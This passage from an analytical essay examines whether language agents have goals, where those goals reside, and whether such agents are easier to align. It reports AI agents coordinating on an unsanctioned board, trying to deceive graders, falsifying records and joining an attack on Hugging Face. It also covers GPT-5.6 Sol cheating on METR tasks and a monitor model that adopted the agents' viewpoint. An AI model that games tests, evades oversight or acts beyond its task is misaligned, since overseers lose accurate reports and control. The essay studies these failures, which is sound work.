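According to the paper, the first two points leave the model with no incentive to mislead and no information about which answers would steer the agent. The other two are meant to stop the model from carrying out a scheme over time, even if it had one.

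The argument fits the characters of Smallville fairly well. Their program sends the model separate prompts, such as one about how important a memory is, and turns the answers into actions itself. Many agents in 2026 work differently, and an incident in July of that year provides some evidence about each of the four points.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened, based on six days of work at OpenAI. Many of the tasks couldn't be solved in the intended way, though OpenAI hadn't planned this. An agent stuck on one of them found it could leave short messages in a shared internal system where other agents would see them, and it asked for help.

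By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. Most were looking for ways to trick the program that would grade them. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the grading worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The board provided much of what a scaffold normally provides. One agent posted its research notes for a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining computing budget. The newcomer then coordinated the work of hundreds of other agents. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others.

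These agents differed from case 5 because they needed the tools OpenAI gave them to reach the board. But the memory and plans that coordinated them lay outside the scaffold OpenAI supplied. An investigator who tested only that scaffold would have missed much of what guided the agents' behaviour.

These systems were language agents on the combined definition, because their tools and stored messages clearly affected what they did next. Fowler's stricter version seems to exclude them, because it rules out systems that use their scaffold in an unintended way. That result is awkward, since these systems spent days keeping records, dividing up work and changing their plans. It is also a reason to prefer the wider version, which doesn't require a developer to have intended the use.

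### How the four claims hold up

In most systems that use tools, the model is told that it is driving an agent. A model can't ask for an email to be sent unless its prompt explains that it can, and developers now train models on tasks that involve tools. The agents in July reasoned about their remaining budgets and about other agents running alongside them. One researcher told METR that training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases. A developer could still hide this from the model by having it write plans that a separate program carries out, as in Smallville.

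The agents had some knowledge of the architecture, though it was patchy, so the claim that the model knows nothing about it is also too strong. They correctly concluded that the log files in their workspace weren't the official record of what they had done. They had also read a research paper about the benchmark, and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to deceive it. Evidently, a model can try to manipulate its situation without understanding it accurately. The task made it obvious that the agents were being graded, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have recognised a disguised test.

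An agent's weights don't change while it runs, but a lasting aim doesn't necessarily have to be written down. If a model's weights give it a preference for the boathouse, every call starts with that preference, which is more stable because the weights are fixed. The incident is a modest example of copies of a model arriving at the same idea without telling each other. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. A shared tendency like this might be enough for a simple aim, but a plan that depends on earlier events would still need a record.

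The claim about readability has the strongest support. Investigators could read the messages and the agents' written reasoning afterwards, and the agents often stated openly that they were trying to cheat. Agents falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

However, readable text protects people only if they read and understand it. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the messages were full of abbreviations. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. The same problem could affect a safeguard that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest,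 in which a second model checks each plan for danger.

There is also evidence that models' written reasoning sometimes leaves out things that influenced their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent's prompts wouldn't contain the kind of biased hints that produced this result, and that they couldn't reproduce it with GPT-4. But prompts can include text that developers didn't write. For example, an agent planning a party reads emails from venues, whose owners have an incentive to include hints that favour their own venue.

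None of this shows that a model has secretly pursued a long-term goal inside a language agent. The aims the agents expressed in July were to pass their assigned tasks and help other agents do the same. The incident therefore undermines the claims about what a model knows, but it isn't a counterexample to the conclusion.

Even if all four claims were true, they wouldn't rule out case 5. The model in that case doesn't need to understand the planner's architecture or hide anything in its memory, because its replies go straight to the user. Someone who inspected the stored plans would find a guest limit, a date in June and a note about three quotes, but they would have to read the conversation to learn about the boathouse.

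## Whether the agent is the model, the whole system or the character it plays

Someone reading the conversation could see the campaign for the boathouse but couldn't tell whether the trained network, the whole party planner or a persuasive character played by the network was conducting it. The definitions also differ on what the agent is, so two people can agree that a party planner is pursuing a goal but disagree about what has the goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition can apply to a bare model, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's to a model with its files of sentences. The combined definition can apply to a model with its scaffold, and a behavioural definition to whatever the observer counts as the system.

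### Four candidates

Case 4 is a good test because its store contains an explicit goal, that the party should take place before the end of June. At least four things could have this goal:

- **The trained model**, a fixed set of weights. The same weights may be running thousands of other planners, some with parties in December, so it would be odd to say that the model wants a party in June. At most, it has a general tendency to pursue the goals in its prompts.
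- **The model with its scaffold**, including the program, the store and the email account. This is what the user installed.
- **One running instance**, a particular execution of the system that starts and stops at particular times.
- **The character** that the text portrays, such as a cheerful organiser who worries about the guest list.

The differences show up when something changes:

| Candidate | The developer switches to another model but keeps the store | The developer copies the store and runs both copies | The program restarts overnight |
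|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained model** | A different agent | One agent, used twice | The same agent |
| **Model with its scaffold** | Arguably the same agent with a new part | Two agents | The same agent |
| **Running instance** | A new agent | Two agents | A new agent |
| **Character** | The same character, if the new model plays it in the same way | Two characters that start out alike | The same character |

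### The character and its simulator

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish the characters a chatbot plays, which they call simulacra, from the simulator that produces them. The simulator consists of a language model, the procedure that samples its tokens and a user interface. In their view, it has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, but a simulacrum can play the part of someone who has all three. On this account, a chatbot that threatens a user is playing a character who makes threats, and the threat is not evidence that the model has goals of its own.

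The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because the model doesn't choose a part in advance and stick to it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot can answer every question without having settled on an object. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Similarly, many characters are possible at the start of a conversation, and each message rules some of them out.

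A footnote mentions that the chatbot could easily fix this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. The store in case 4 does the same for the party. If someone regenerated the planner's reply ten times, all ten would probably give the end of June as the deadline, because that date is in the prompt. Case 6 has no store, but an investigator could regenerate the first few replies to see whether they already favour the boathouse. If they favour a different venue each time, the campaign may have begun with a chance suggestion that later replies built on.

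On this account, the character has the goal in case 4, and only in the sense that Hamlet wants revenge. Unlike Hamlet, though, a character played by a model with the right tools can book a venue. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look moot once the role-play affects the world, whether through the user or through tools such as email. Their account also focuses on base models, which have had no reinforcement learning. Such training could give a network tendencies that appear in every character it plays, so it is less clear that there is nothing behind the role in current models.

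### Whether the character lasts

A character can pursue a goal only if the character itself lasts long enough. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) reports his point that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process one step of a conversation, with only the text to connect them. Similarly, a doctor who takes over from another with the help of clinical notes doesn't become the same doctor.

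Keeling and Street reply that two doctors differ in their memories and dispositions, whereas two copies of a model don't. They acknowledge that this doesn't help if the provider switches to a smaller model halfway through the conversation. Their main reply is that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do, and was never inside a model. The text records the character's state. They rely on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. On this view, the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the only practical way to predict the conversation.

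This standard need not give minds to the characters in a role-playing game. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a subservient bard. The characters' wishes help to predict the game, but the two players' minds explain it more simply than four minds would. The same reasoning would rule out a mind for the party planner's character if the model had a settled mind that explained all its performances. Keeling and Street reject that explanation for chats with language models, though they claim only that their view is plausible and don't argue for Dennett's theory itself.

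Chalmers (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not to abstract models or hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports his comparison with an online shopping cart, which may run on many machines even though the customer deals with a single cart. Chalmers calls these entities at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, worries that "quasi" applies too broadly, since even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user.

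In case 4, the planner writes to venues, guests and the user in separate conversations, and works overnight when nobody is there to form a picture of its character. The store connects these activities, so it is the nearest equivalent to Chalmers's thread. On his view, the goal would belong to a virtual planner that lasts as long as the store does. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) ends up with something like the Buddhist idea of emptiness, but a system could keep looking for a venue without being a self in any richer sense.

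### Four conditions for identifying an agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a language agent is stable enough to have goals in the normal sense. They argue that an agent of any kind must meet four conditions:

- identifiability: an observer has clear criteria for what the agent is, and can tell it apart from its environment and from other agents;
- continuity: it remains the same agent over time within a single run, although it can change;
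- persistence: it remains the same agent across separate runs, and small disturbances don't dissolve it;
- consistency: its descriptions and outputs don't contradict each other, and its actions fit its goals.

According to Perrier and Bennett, language models undermine these conditions because they are stateless, their outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can greatly alter those outputs, and everything reaches them as text. Scaffolding only partly solves the problem. Memory is just more text in the prompt, and the next output can contradict it. If two agents share a model and have overlapping memories, it is unclear whether they are distinct. Tools leave a log of actions, but the same instruction may lead to a different tool call next time. Even a planning module records its progress as text, so a single contradictory token could derail the plan.

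This shows that scaffolding can't guarantee the four conditions, but a particular system may still meet them well enough. Suppose someone runs the planner in case 4 a hundred times. The menus and the wording of the emails differ in every run, but the planner collects three quotes before booking in 97 of them, so its behaviour is very stable in the respect that matters for this goal. Perrier and Bennett accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question and recommend measuring it.

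They also respond to the objection that people and companies vary too, arguing that a person persists however others describe them and that a traditional software agent persists because of its code. But a scaffold also consists of code and stored data, and the code can insert the same goal in every relevant prompt. Overlapping memories make agents harder to count, just as shared members make clubs harder to count, but they don't show that there are no agents. If the planner failed the conditions badly, nothing in case 4 would have the goal, and the outputs would only happen to fit it. If it meets them, the best candidate for having the goal is the model with its scaffold, since the model alone doesn't keep track of the party.

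### When a stored goal is active

A goal can sit in the store without affecting the next step. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe this with a formal model in which the state of a scaffold is

*s* = (*C*, *M*, *π*, *D*)

*C* is the text in the context window, *M* is the content of the memory, *π* is a list of on/off settings, and *D* is the set of retrieved documents the program has inserted. In the paper's example of an assistant that should protect privacy, a privacy note in *M* stays inactive until the program retrieves it into the text the model processes.

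Most decisions depend on several commitments at once. For a window of several steps, Perrier and Bennett distinguish two conditions:

- occurrence: each commitment is active at some step in the window;
- co-instantiation: all the commitments are active at the same step.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse, just as a week can include rain and sunshine without a moment that has both. Suppose the planner's program retrieves only the stored sentences that seem relevant to the current task:

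| Step | Forty guests at most | Before the end of June | Three quotes before booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the guest list | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Ask venues for prices | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Accept the first offer | Active | Active | Inactive |

Each of the three commitments occurs at some step, but no step has all three, and the planner books after a single quote. A user who asked about the rules one at a time might get three correct answers, because each question would bring up the relevant sentence.

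The paper turns the two conditions into scores. Weak persistence is the proportion of windows with occurrence, and strong persistence is the proportion with co-instantiation. If all three commitments appear somewhere in 18 out of 20 windows but together in only 8, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Perrier and Bennett leave measuring such scores in real systems to future work. Even a high score for strong persistence could mislead, since the commitments might appear together while the planner drafts a menu but not when it makes a booking. An evaluator could avoid this by using one-step windows taken at the moment of booking.

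The definition of "active" is not entirely consistent. The general definition counts a memory entry as active if it exists in *M*, whereas the privacy example requires the program to retrieve it. The example fits better with the paper's claim that a commitment can't constrain the next action unless it is effectively present in the model's text. But this claim is too strong, because a program could block the booking tool until three quotes have arrived without telling the model, or the model could have learned in training to collect quotes. Text in the prompt may also have no effect, as with the unused plans in case 5.

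An inactive goal can still belong to the system, just as the planner remains a language agent while it is idle overnight.

### Borrowed machinery and extended minds

An extreme idea of a scaffolded agent is an entity that achieves its goals only through agentic machinery that isn't its own, much as a virus reproduces by using the machinery of the cells it infects. A person with a hammer doesn't fit this description, because a hammer has no agentic machinery.

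In case 4, the stored goal is the closest thing to a virus. The sentence about June can't plan anything, but the model makes plans based on it and the program carries them out. If the user pasted it into a different planner, that planner would start looking for dates in June. Still, it's a stretch to call a sentence an agent. The model also depends on the rest of the system, since it can't remember the party or send an email without the program. Whether the machinery is borrowed therefore depends on where the agent's boundary lies. The planner as a whole borrows little, because the model, program and store are all parts of it. An AI company may own the weights, a developer the program and the user the email account, but legal ownership doesn't determine where the boundary lies or whose goal the party is.

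The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that external tools can become part of the thinker, a view called the extended mind thesis. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* applies the thesis to language models and retells its best-known example. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has a very poor memory and writes everything down in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address in it and goes too. The notebook plays much the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his mind.

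If the model in case 4 is like Otto and the store is like his notebook, the goal belongs to the model, extended by the store. But Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he opens his notebook, which only tells him where to go. The planner's store supplies the goal itself as well as the information needed to reach it. The store could equally be the user's notebook, since the user chose the deadline and relies on the planner to keep track of it. The goal would then be the user's, and the planner would be an unusually active part of the user's mind. That seems reasonable for the deadline, but less so for a plan that the planner made and the user has never read.

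Trott also discusses the worry that minds could expand without limit, until they include the whole internet. He responds by asking which components produce a particular behaviour and treating those as the cognitive system for that behaviour. When the planner books a venue, that system might include the model, the store, the calendar and the venue's web page, but not the program's spellchecker. An investigator could use ablation to check which components belong in the system.

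### The Cartesian split

Otto's notebook takes over only his memory, but software outside the model can handle a language agent's memory, its selection of actions and its connection to the outside world. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an agent as a trained model, the "predictive core", coupled to a surrounding program, the "engineered runtime". The name refers to Descartes's division between mind and body, but the paper uses it only to describe where control is located and makes no claim about minds. The runtime applies rules, such as when to retry and when to stop, which the core can access only if the runtime includes them in the prompt. Brains have no such division, because their ability to predict evolved as part of controlling behaviour.

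An agent's persistence can come from the model or from the runtime. If a venue's email server is down, the runtime might resend the planner's message five times, although the model wrote it only once. If the venue then declines and the model proposes another venue, that persistence comes from the model. A measurement of how persistently the planner pursued its goal would combine the two.

The split concerns how an agent runs, not how developers trained it. A model with extensive reinforcement learning is still a predictive core if a separate program manages its memory, permissions and stopping rules. But developers can build agents in which the learned system handles more of these functions itself. If a future planner stored the June deadline in its network's internal state instead of a file, the model would be a much stronger candidate for having the goal. In case 4, the runtime stores the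 goal and the core interprets it, so it is more natural to attribute the goal to both together.

### Agency as a social relation

These accounts all locate the agent in the system or in the text it produces. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to machines in social situations, not a property of a model. They say this attribution involves accountability, meaning that an agent can be praised or blamed, can claim a right to act as it did, and can have duties to others. Timaite and Castelle found that influential definitions from 1990s AI research nearly all treated agency as an individual property and left accountability out.

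Timaite and Castelle suggest asking whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, expect it to answer for its actions, or give it a present and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system is not an agent in their sense. They also warn that companies could avoid blame by attributing agency to their products. If the planner in case 4 loses the user's deposit, the user will probably demand the money back from the company that sells the planner. On the relational view, the goal then belongs to the people who answer for the planner, or to an arrangement that includes the user, the company and the software.

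This view is useful for deciding who should refund the deposit, but less useful for predicting what the planner will do next. A planner that nobody holds accountable would still look for another venue after a cancellation. Timaite and Castelle consider agency meaningless without accountability. That seems too strong, because biologists study the behaviour of bacteria as a form of agency without holding the bacteria accountable.

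One of their reasons also applies more to a bare model than to case 4. They think blaming current systems would be inconsequential because the models don't keep learning after training. But if the user complains about a hasty booking, the planner could store the complaint and collect more quotes next time. The whole system would then have responded to the blame without any change to the model's weights, though this is still far from having a duty to the user.

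### Agency without a single agent

An agent's goals may not need to belong to the same thing that plans and acts on them. Agents generally need goals, an understanding of their situation, the ability to plan, and some means of acting. A person has all four, but they can also be divided among different people or systems. An executor plans and acts to carry out the wishes in someone else's will, and a navigation app can plan a route without having a destination of its own.

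In case 4, the store holds the goal, and the model makes the plans. Knowledge of the situation comes from the store, the model's training and the latest emails, while the program and the email account provide the means of acting. None of these parts has to be an agent. On this view, asking which part has the goal is like asking which player in an orchestra is playing the symphony. The goal can be found in the store, but it works as a goal only because of how the other parts use it.

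Some attributions are still better than others, and an investigator can test them by replacing one part at a time. Suppose the developer swaps the model for one from another company and keeps the store. If the planner still works towards a party in June, the goal doesn't depend on the original model. If the investigator then clears the store and both the goal and its deadline disappear, the store was supplying them. Together, these results would support attributing the goal to the planner as a whole.

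The boathouse campaign in case 5 might instead continue after someone clears the store and end when a new model takes over. The preference for the boathouse would then depend on the original model, or on a character that the model tends to play. To tell these apart, the investigator could instruct the model to play a gruff caterer in one conversation and a nervous host in another. If both characters promote the boathouse, the preference probably depends on the model rather than the character.

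## Whether language agents are easier to make safe

Where a goal is stored affects how people can change it. The user in case 4 can open the planner's store, find the sentence about the end of June and replace "June" with "July". If a preference for the boathouse comes from the network's weights, there is no such sentence to edit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base a safety argument on this difference. They claim that the rise of language agents, which they define by their stored sentences, makes it much less likely that people will lose control of an advanced AI system.

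The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an agent that can form complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals and pursue them effectively. The estimate covers the risk that humans lose control of such a system and that this leads to an existential catastrophe, but excludes catastrophes that people cause on purpose. In this argument, a system is fully aligned if the probability that it will seek power is acceptably low.

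### Three problems with trained goals

Developers usually give a network a goal indirectly, by writing a function that scores its behaviour and using a training program to adjust the weights to improve the score. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe three problems with this method.

Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function scores something other than what the developers want. One research team wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent raised the underside by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Human judges can cause the same problem. When people rated an agent on whether it had grasped a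 ball, it learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward function is right but the system learns a different goal that worked well enough in training. One agent was trained to open chests in an environment with many chests and few keys. In a new environment with few chests and many keys, it collected keys for their own sake. Another agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Confusing means with ends is especially worrying with power. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system that makes this mistake might come to want power for its own sake.

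Uninterpretability means that people can't understand how a system reaches its decisions. A single artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars, which makes it hard to work out a network's reasons by examining its parts. When the Go program AlphaGo beat a top human player, commentators took its 37th move for a mistake, but the move proved pivotal. Uninterpretability makes bad decisions harder to detect, because people can't ask for the reasons and check them as they ordinarily would, but it doesn't make a system misaligned.

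### What a written goal changes

A language agent's goal is an ordinary sentence, such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." The developer doesn't need to define a reward function based on height, because a model like GPT-4 already encodes the fact that flipping a brick is a bad way to stack it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the same common-sense knowledge to help in unfamiliar situations. An agent with the goal of opening chests and the information that keys open them should pick up only as many keys as it needs. A developer who cares about shape and not colour can write that into the goal, even if every diagonal line so far has been yellow.

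Stored sentences also help with oversight. A developer can add a constraint such as "Do not harm humans". A person or a less capable AI system can read the stored plans and disable an agent that plans to seek power. The network is still hard to interpret, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human neurons are too, and people can still explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

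They test the idea on a situation no human has faced. A language agent controls a submersible that mines the seabed, out of contact with its owners, and discovers an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might dangerously continue mining, but reply that a human might too, and that the agent would probably still write down understandable reasons for its choice.

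The argument is weakest where it relies on the model that interprets the sentences. A written goal replaces the agent's reward function, but developers also used reward functions to train the model. One of the paper's own examples of goal misgeneralisation is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, and which also explained how to steal without getting caught. A sentence like "Find a venue for forty people" therefore avoids the old problems only if the model understands what the user means and also tends to act on it. The Lego example supports the claim about understanding but gives much less evidence of the tendency to act on it.

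### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their estimate of the effect on risk on an analysis by Carlsmith (2021), which breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. They use four of his propositions, all conditional on the development of AGI. Each probability in the table also assumes that the propositions above it are true.

| Proposition | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With milder reductions |
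|---|---|---|---|
| AGI systems that are unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than similarly capable systems without this property | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
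| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

In their judgement, language agents make the first proposition "very substantially" less likely, because developers can state goals and constraints in plain language. They make the second moderately less likely, because fewer inputs should lead to power-seeking, and the third very substantially less likely, because their plans are readable, so people can detect and stop them early. The likelihood of the fourth stays the same.

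The two calculations differ in what these phrases mean. In the first, "very substantially" means division by ten and "moderately" means division by two:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

In the second, the phrases mean reductions of 50% and 25%:

0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

The first version divides the total risk by 200 and the second by about 5. The paper's introduction suggests a roughly tenfold reduction, which would leave a risk of about 1%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find it hard to assign precise probabilities, and they present the figures as illustrations. The calculations show which steps the argument affects, but the size of the reduction depends almost entirely on the number someone assigns to "very substantially".

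### How many systems would have to be language agents

The result also depends on how many advanced systems are language agents. Suppose that a fifth of them are, with a risk of 0.05%, while the rest keep the original risk of 9.88%. A simple average gives

0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 9.88% ≈ 7.9%

With the milder figure of 1.9% for language agents, the average is 8.3%. If most systems are not language agents, it hardly matters how safe language agents are. Even this average may be too optimistic, since one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

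This illustration doesn't expose an error in the original calculation, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their figures already reflect both how safe language agents are and how widely they expect developers to deploy them. They expect wide deployment because language agents plan better than rival systems and are easier to use, customers and governments prefer systems they can understand, and the safety benefits should attract investment. They add that AI researchers can help bring about this deployment.

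But on the same simple average, even if language agents posed no risk, they would have to make up 99.5% of advanced systems for the total risk to fall to 0.05%, and about 81% for it to fall to 1.9%. The required shares would be lower only if the spread of language agents also made other systems safer.

The argument therefore claims both that language agents are easier to align than other advanced systems and that most advanced systems will be language agents. A language agent ignoring the obvious meaning of its written goal counts against the first claim. The first claim could still be true if developers build a different kind of system, but that would count against the second.

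The definition of a language agent determines which claim a piece of evidence affects. Under a narrow definition that requires close similarity to the characters of Smallville, few current agents qualify. Their misbehaviour is then little evidence about whether language agents are easier to make safe, but the claim that language agents will be widely deployed looks weak. The deployment claim looks strong under a broad definition that includes any model pursuing a written goal in a loop, but every failure of such a system is then relevant to the safety claim. Someone who used the broad definition to predict wide deployment and the narrow one to dismiss failures would be making two different arguments.

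### Agency from scaffolding and agency from training

Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *On the future of language models*, makes a related claim that depends less on exactly how the scaffold works. A model that only predicts text isn't much like an agent, so if a system built from such models behaves like one, its agency must have come from somewhere. He suggests three possible sources:

- emulation: the model imitates a person or another agent that appears in its training text;
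- selection: developers finetune the model, meaning that they train it further to do well on a particular task, and this favours models that behave like agents;
- scaffolding: a prompt gives the model an explicit goal and requests plans, and a program turns the answers into new prompts that put the plans into action.

The model could be campaigning for the boathouse because it is playing a pushy salesman (emulation) or because training rewarded replies that led to bookings (selection). In case 4, the pursuit of three quotes comes from scaffolding.

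Cotton-Barratt considers emulation mostly a side issue, because he doubts that it would produce especially competent agents unless people tried hard to find them. One reader objected that an imitation of a competent human could be dangerous enough, citing Joseph Stalin, whose goals conflicted with his citizens' needs. Selection scares Cotton-Barratt, because developers wouldn't really know what goals the resulting agent had. He finds scaffolding promising because the agent would be transparent by construction. It would plan in ordinary text, so people could read its deliberate thoughts, and they could rewrite its goals.

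He expected developers to combine the sources and warned that this could undermine the benefit. If an agent's main goals come from finetuning, it may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, so people can no longer trust the text. He therefore recommended finetuning models to answer limited questions honestly and helpfully, but not to succeed at large tasks in the world. For the party planner, developers could reward the model for accurately summarizing venues' emails, but not for getting the party booked.

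Scaffolds need similar care, because a developer who tries thousands of them on one task and keeps the best might select one with a hidden tendency to pursue that task. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is less likely if the developer tests the scaffolds on a wide variety of tasks.

The main difficulty he discusses is that reinforcement learning could move agency into the model or make the scaffold itself unreadable. AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that, in the long run, general methods that use more computation have consistently outperformed methods with human knowledge built in. If this holds for agents, developers will train the model and scaffold together to improve results, and the parts may stop communicating in plain English.

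Cotton-Barratt takes this seriously but doesn't think it is decisive. Developers could use large amounts of computation to search only among readable scaffolds, with language models proposing the candidates, and this restriction might even speed up the search. They could accept some loss of efficiency, or build tools that translate the agent's private language. A chain of AI systems, each slightly less capable than the one it audits, could help people oversee thoughts too complex for them to follow. Agents could therefore remain transparent, but only if enough developers avoid the kind of training he warned against.

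### Planning and tool use inside the model

Many developers have since chosen that kind of training. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, survey a shift from "pipeline-based" agents to "model-native" ones. In a pipeline-based agent, the action *a* is

*a* = *f*(*π*)

where *π* is the model's own policy, its tendency to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and *f* is whatever the developers' prompts and code do with it. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy simply is the model's policy. Developers have trained the model to plan, choose tools and manage its memory, so less depends on prompts and code.

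The equation describes an ideal, because a program still has to carry out a model-native agent's tool calls. Pipeline-based and model-native agents can even have the same code. Sang and colleagues classify ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and actions, as pipeline-based because its prompt makes the model alternate between the two. If a developer puts a model trained for tool use into the same loop, much of the behaviour that came from the prompt now comes from the weights. Case 3 could be either kind of agent, depending on its model.

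According to the survey, OpenAI's o1 was the first model to learn planning through large-scale reinforcement learning, and o3 learned when and how to use tools as part of its reasoning. AI research assistants changed in the same way. Google's early Deep Research agent followed a carefully designed sequence of steps for searching and writing, while OpenAI trained a version of o3 to work out the whole process itself.

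Sang and colleagues explain the shift from imitation to reinforcement learning partly by the difficulty of producing examples. To teach a model by imitation, people would have to write out every search, dead end and draft that goes into a research report. With reinforcement learning, developers only need a way to score the model's own attempts. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score better than the others.

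This brings back the problem of reward misspecification. Suppose a developer trained a party planner by having it try to book a venue ten times and rewarding the attempts that ended in a booking. If the agent falsely told the owner in two of the successful attempts that the party was for charity, training would reinforce the lie, even if the agent's file of goals still contained the sentence "Be honest with venues". Sang and colleagues report similar difficulties with research agents. Rewarding results may encourage a model to make things up, and it is hard to define a reward for qualities such as insight.

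The way an agent stores its memory affects how much of it people can still read. In MemAct, a system in the survey, the model learns when to store and retrieve information, as if memory were another tool. The model then decides what to keep, but the stored information could remain ordinary text. MemoryLLM instead keeps its memory as internal numerical states, which the network updates as it runs. If case 4 worked like this, the user couldn't open a file and change June to July.

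It is harder to tell how much scaffolds still contribute. When METR tested them in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not seem to complete longer tasks with their developers' own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, than with METR's default scaffolds. Those defaults include ReAct and Triframe, which adds an advisor before every action. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that the choice of scaffold sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

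The two findings are compatible. METR compared complete scaffolds with each other, so its test doesn't show that the models could manage without one, and the leaderboard covers different tasks and scaffolds. Neither finding shows where an agent's goals come from. A scaffold could double an agent's success rate by giving it better tools, even if the agent's goal came entirely from its weights.

Model-native agents are mainly evidence against the claim that most advanced systems will be language agents in the narrow sense, and don't show that a Smallville-style agent is hard to align. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw some of this when they wrote that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, which would give developers a reason to invest in reinforcement learning. They suggested keeping a language agent in charge and using reinforcement learning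 only in modules for narrow tasks, such as operating a particular tool. Model-native training goes much further, because it applies to the model that makes the plans.

### Cheating on plainly worded tasks

The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues gives more direct evidence about whether agents pursue the goals that people write for them. The small model in the experiment sometimes picked up a useless key, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that a language agent would collect only the keys it needs. This suggests that a model's habits can interfere with a clearly stated goal.

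In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a more serious problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident a few weeks later. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

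METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

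| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, but it believes, based partly on other test results from OpenAI, that the model was not far more capable than its best rivals.

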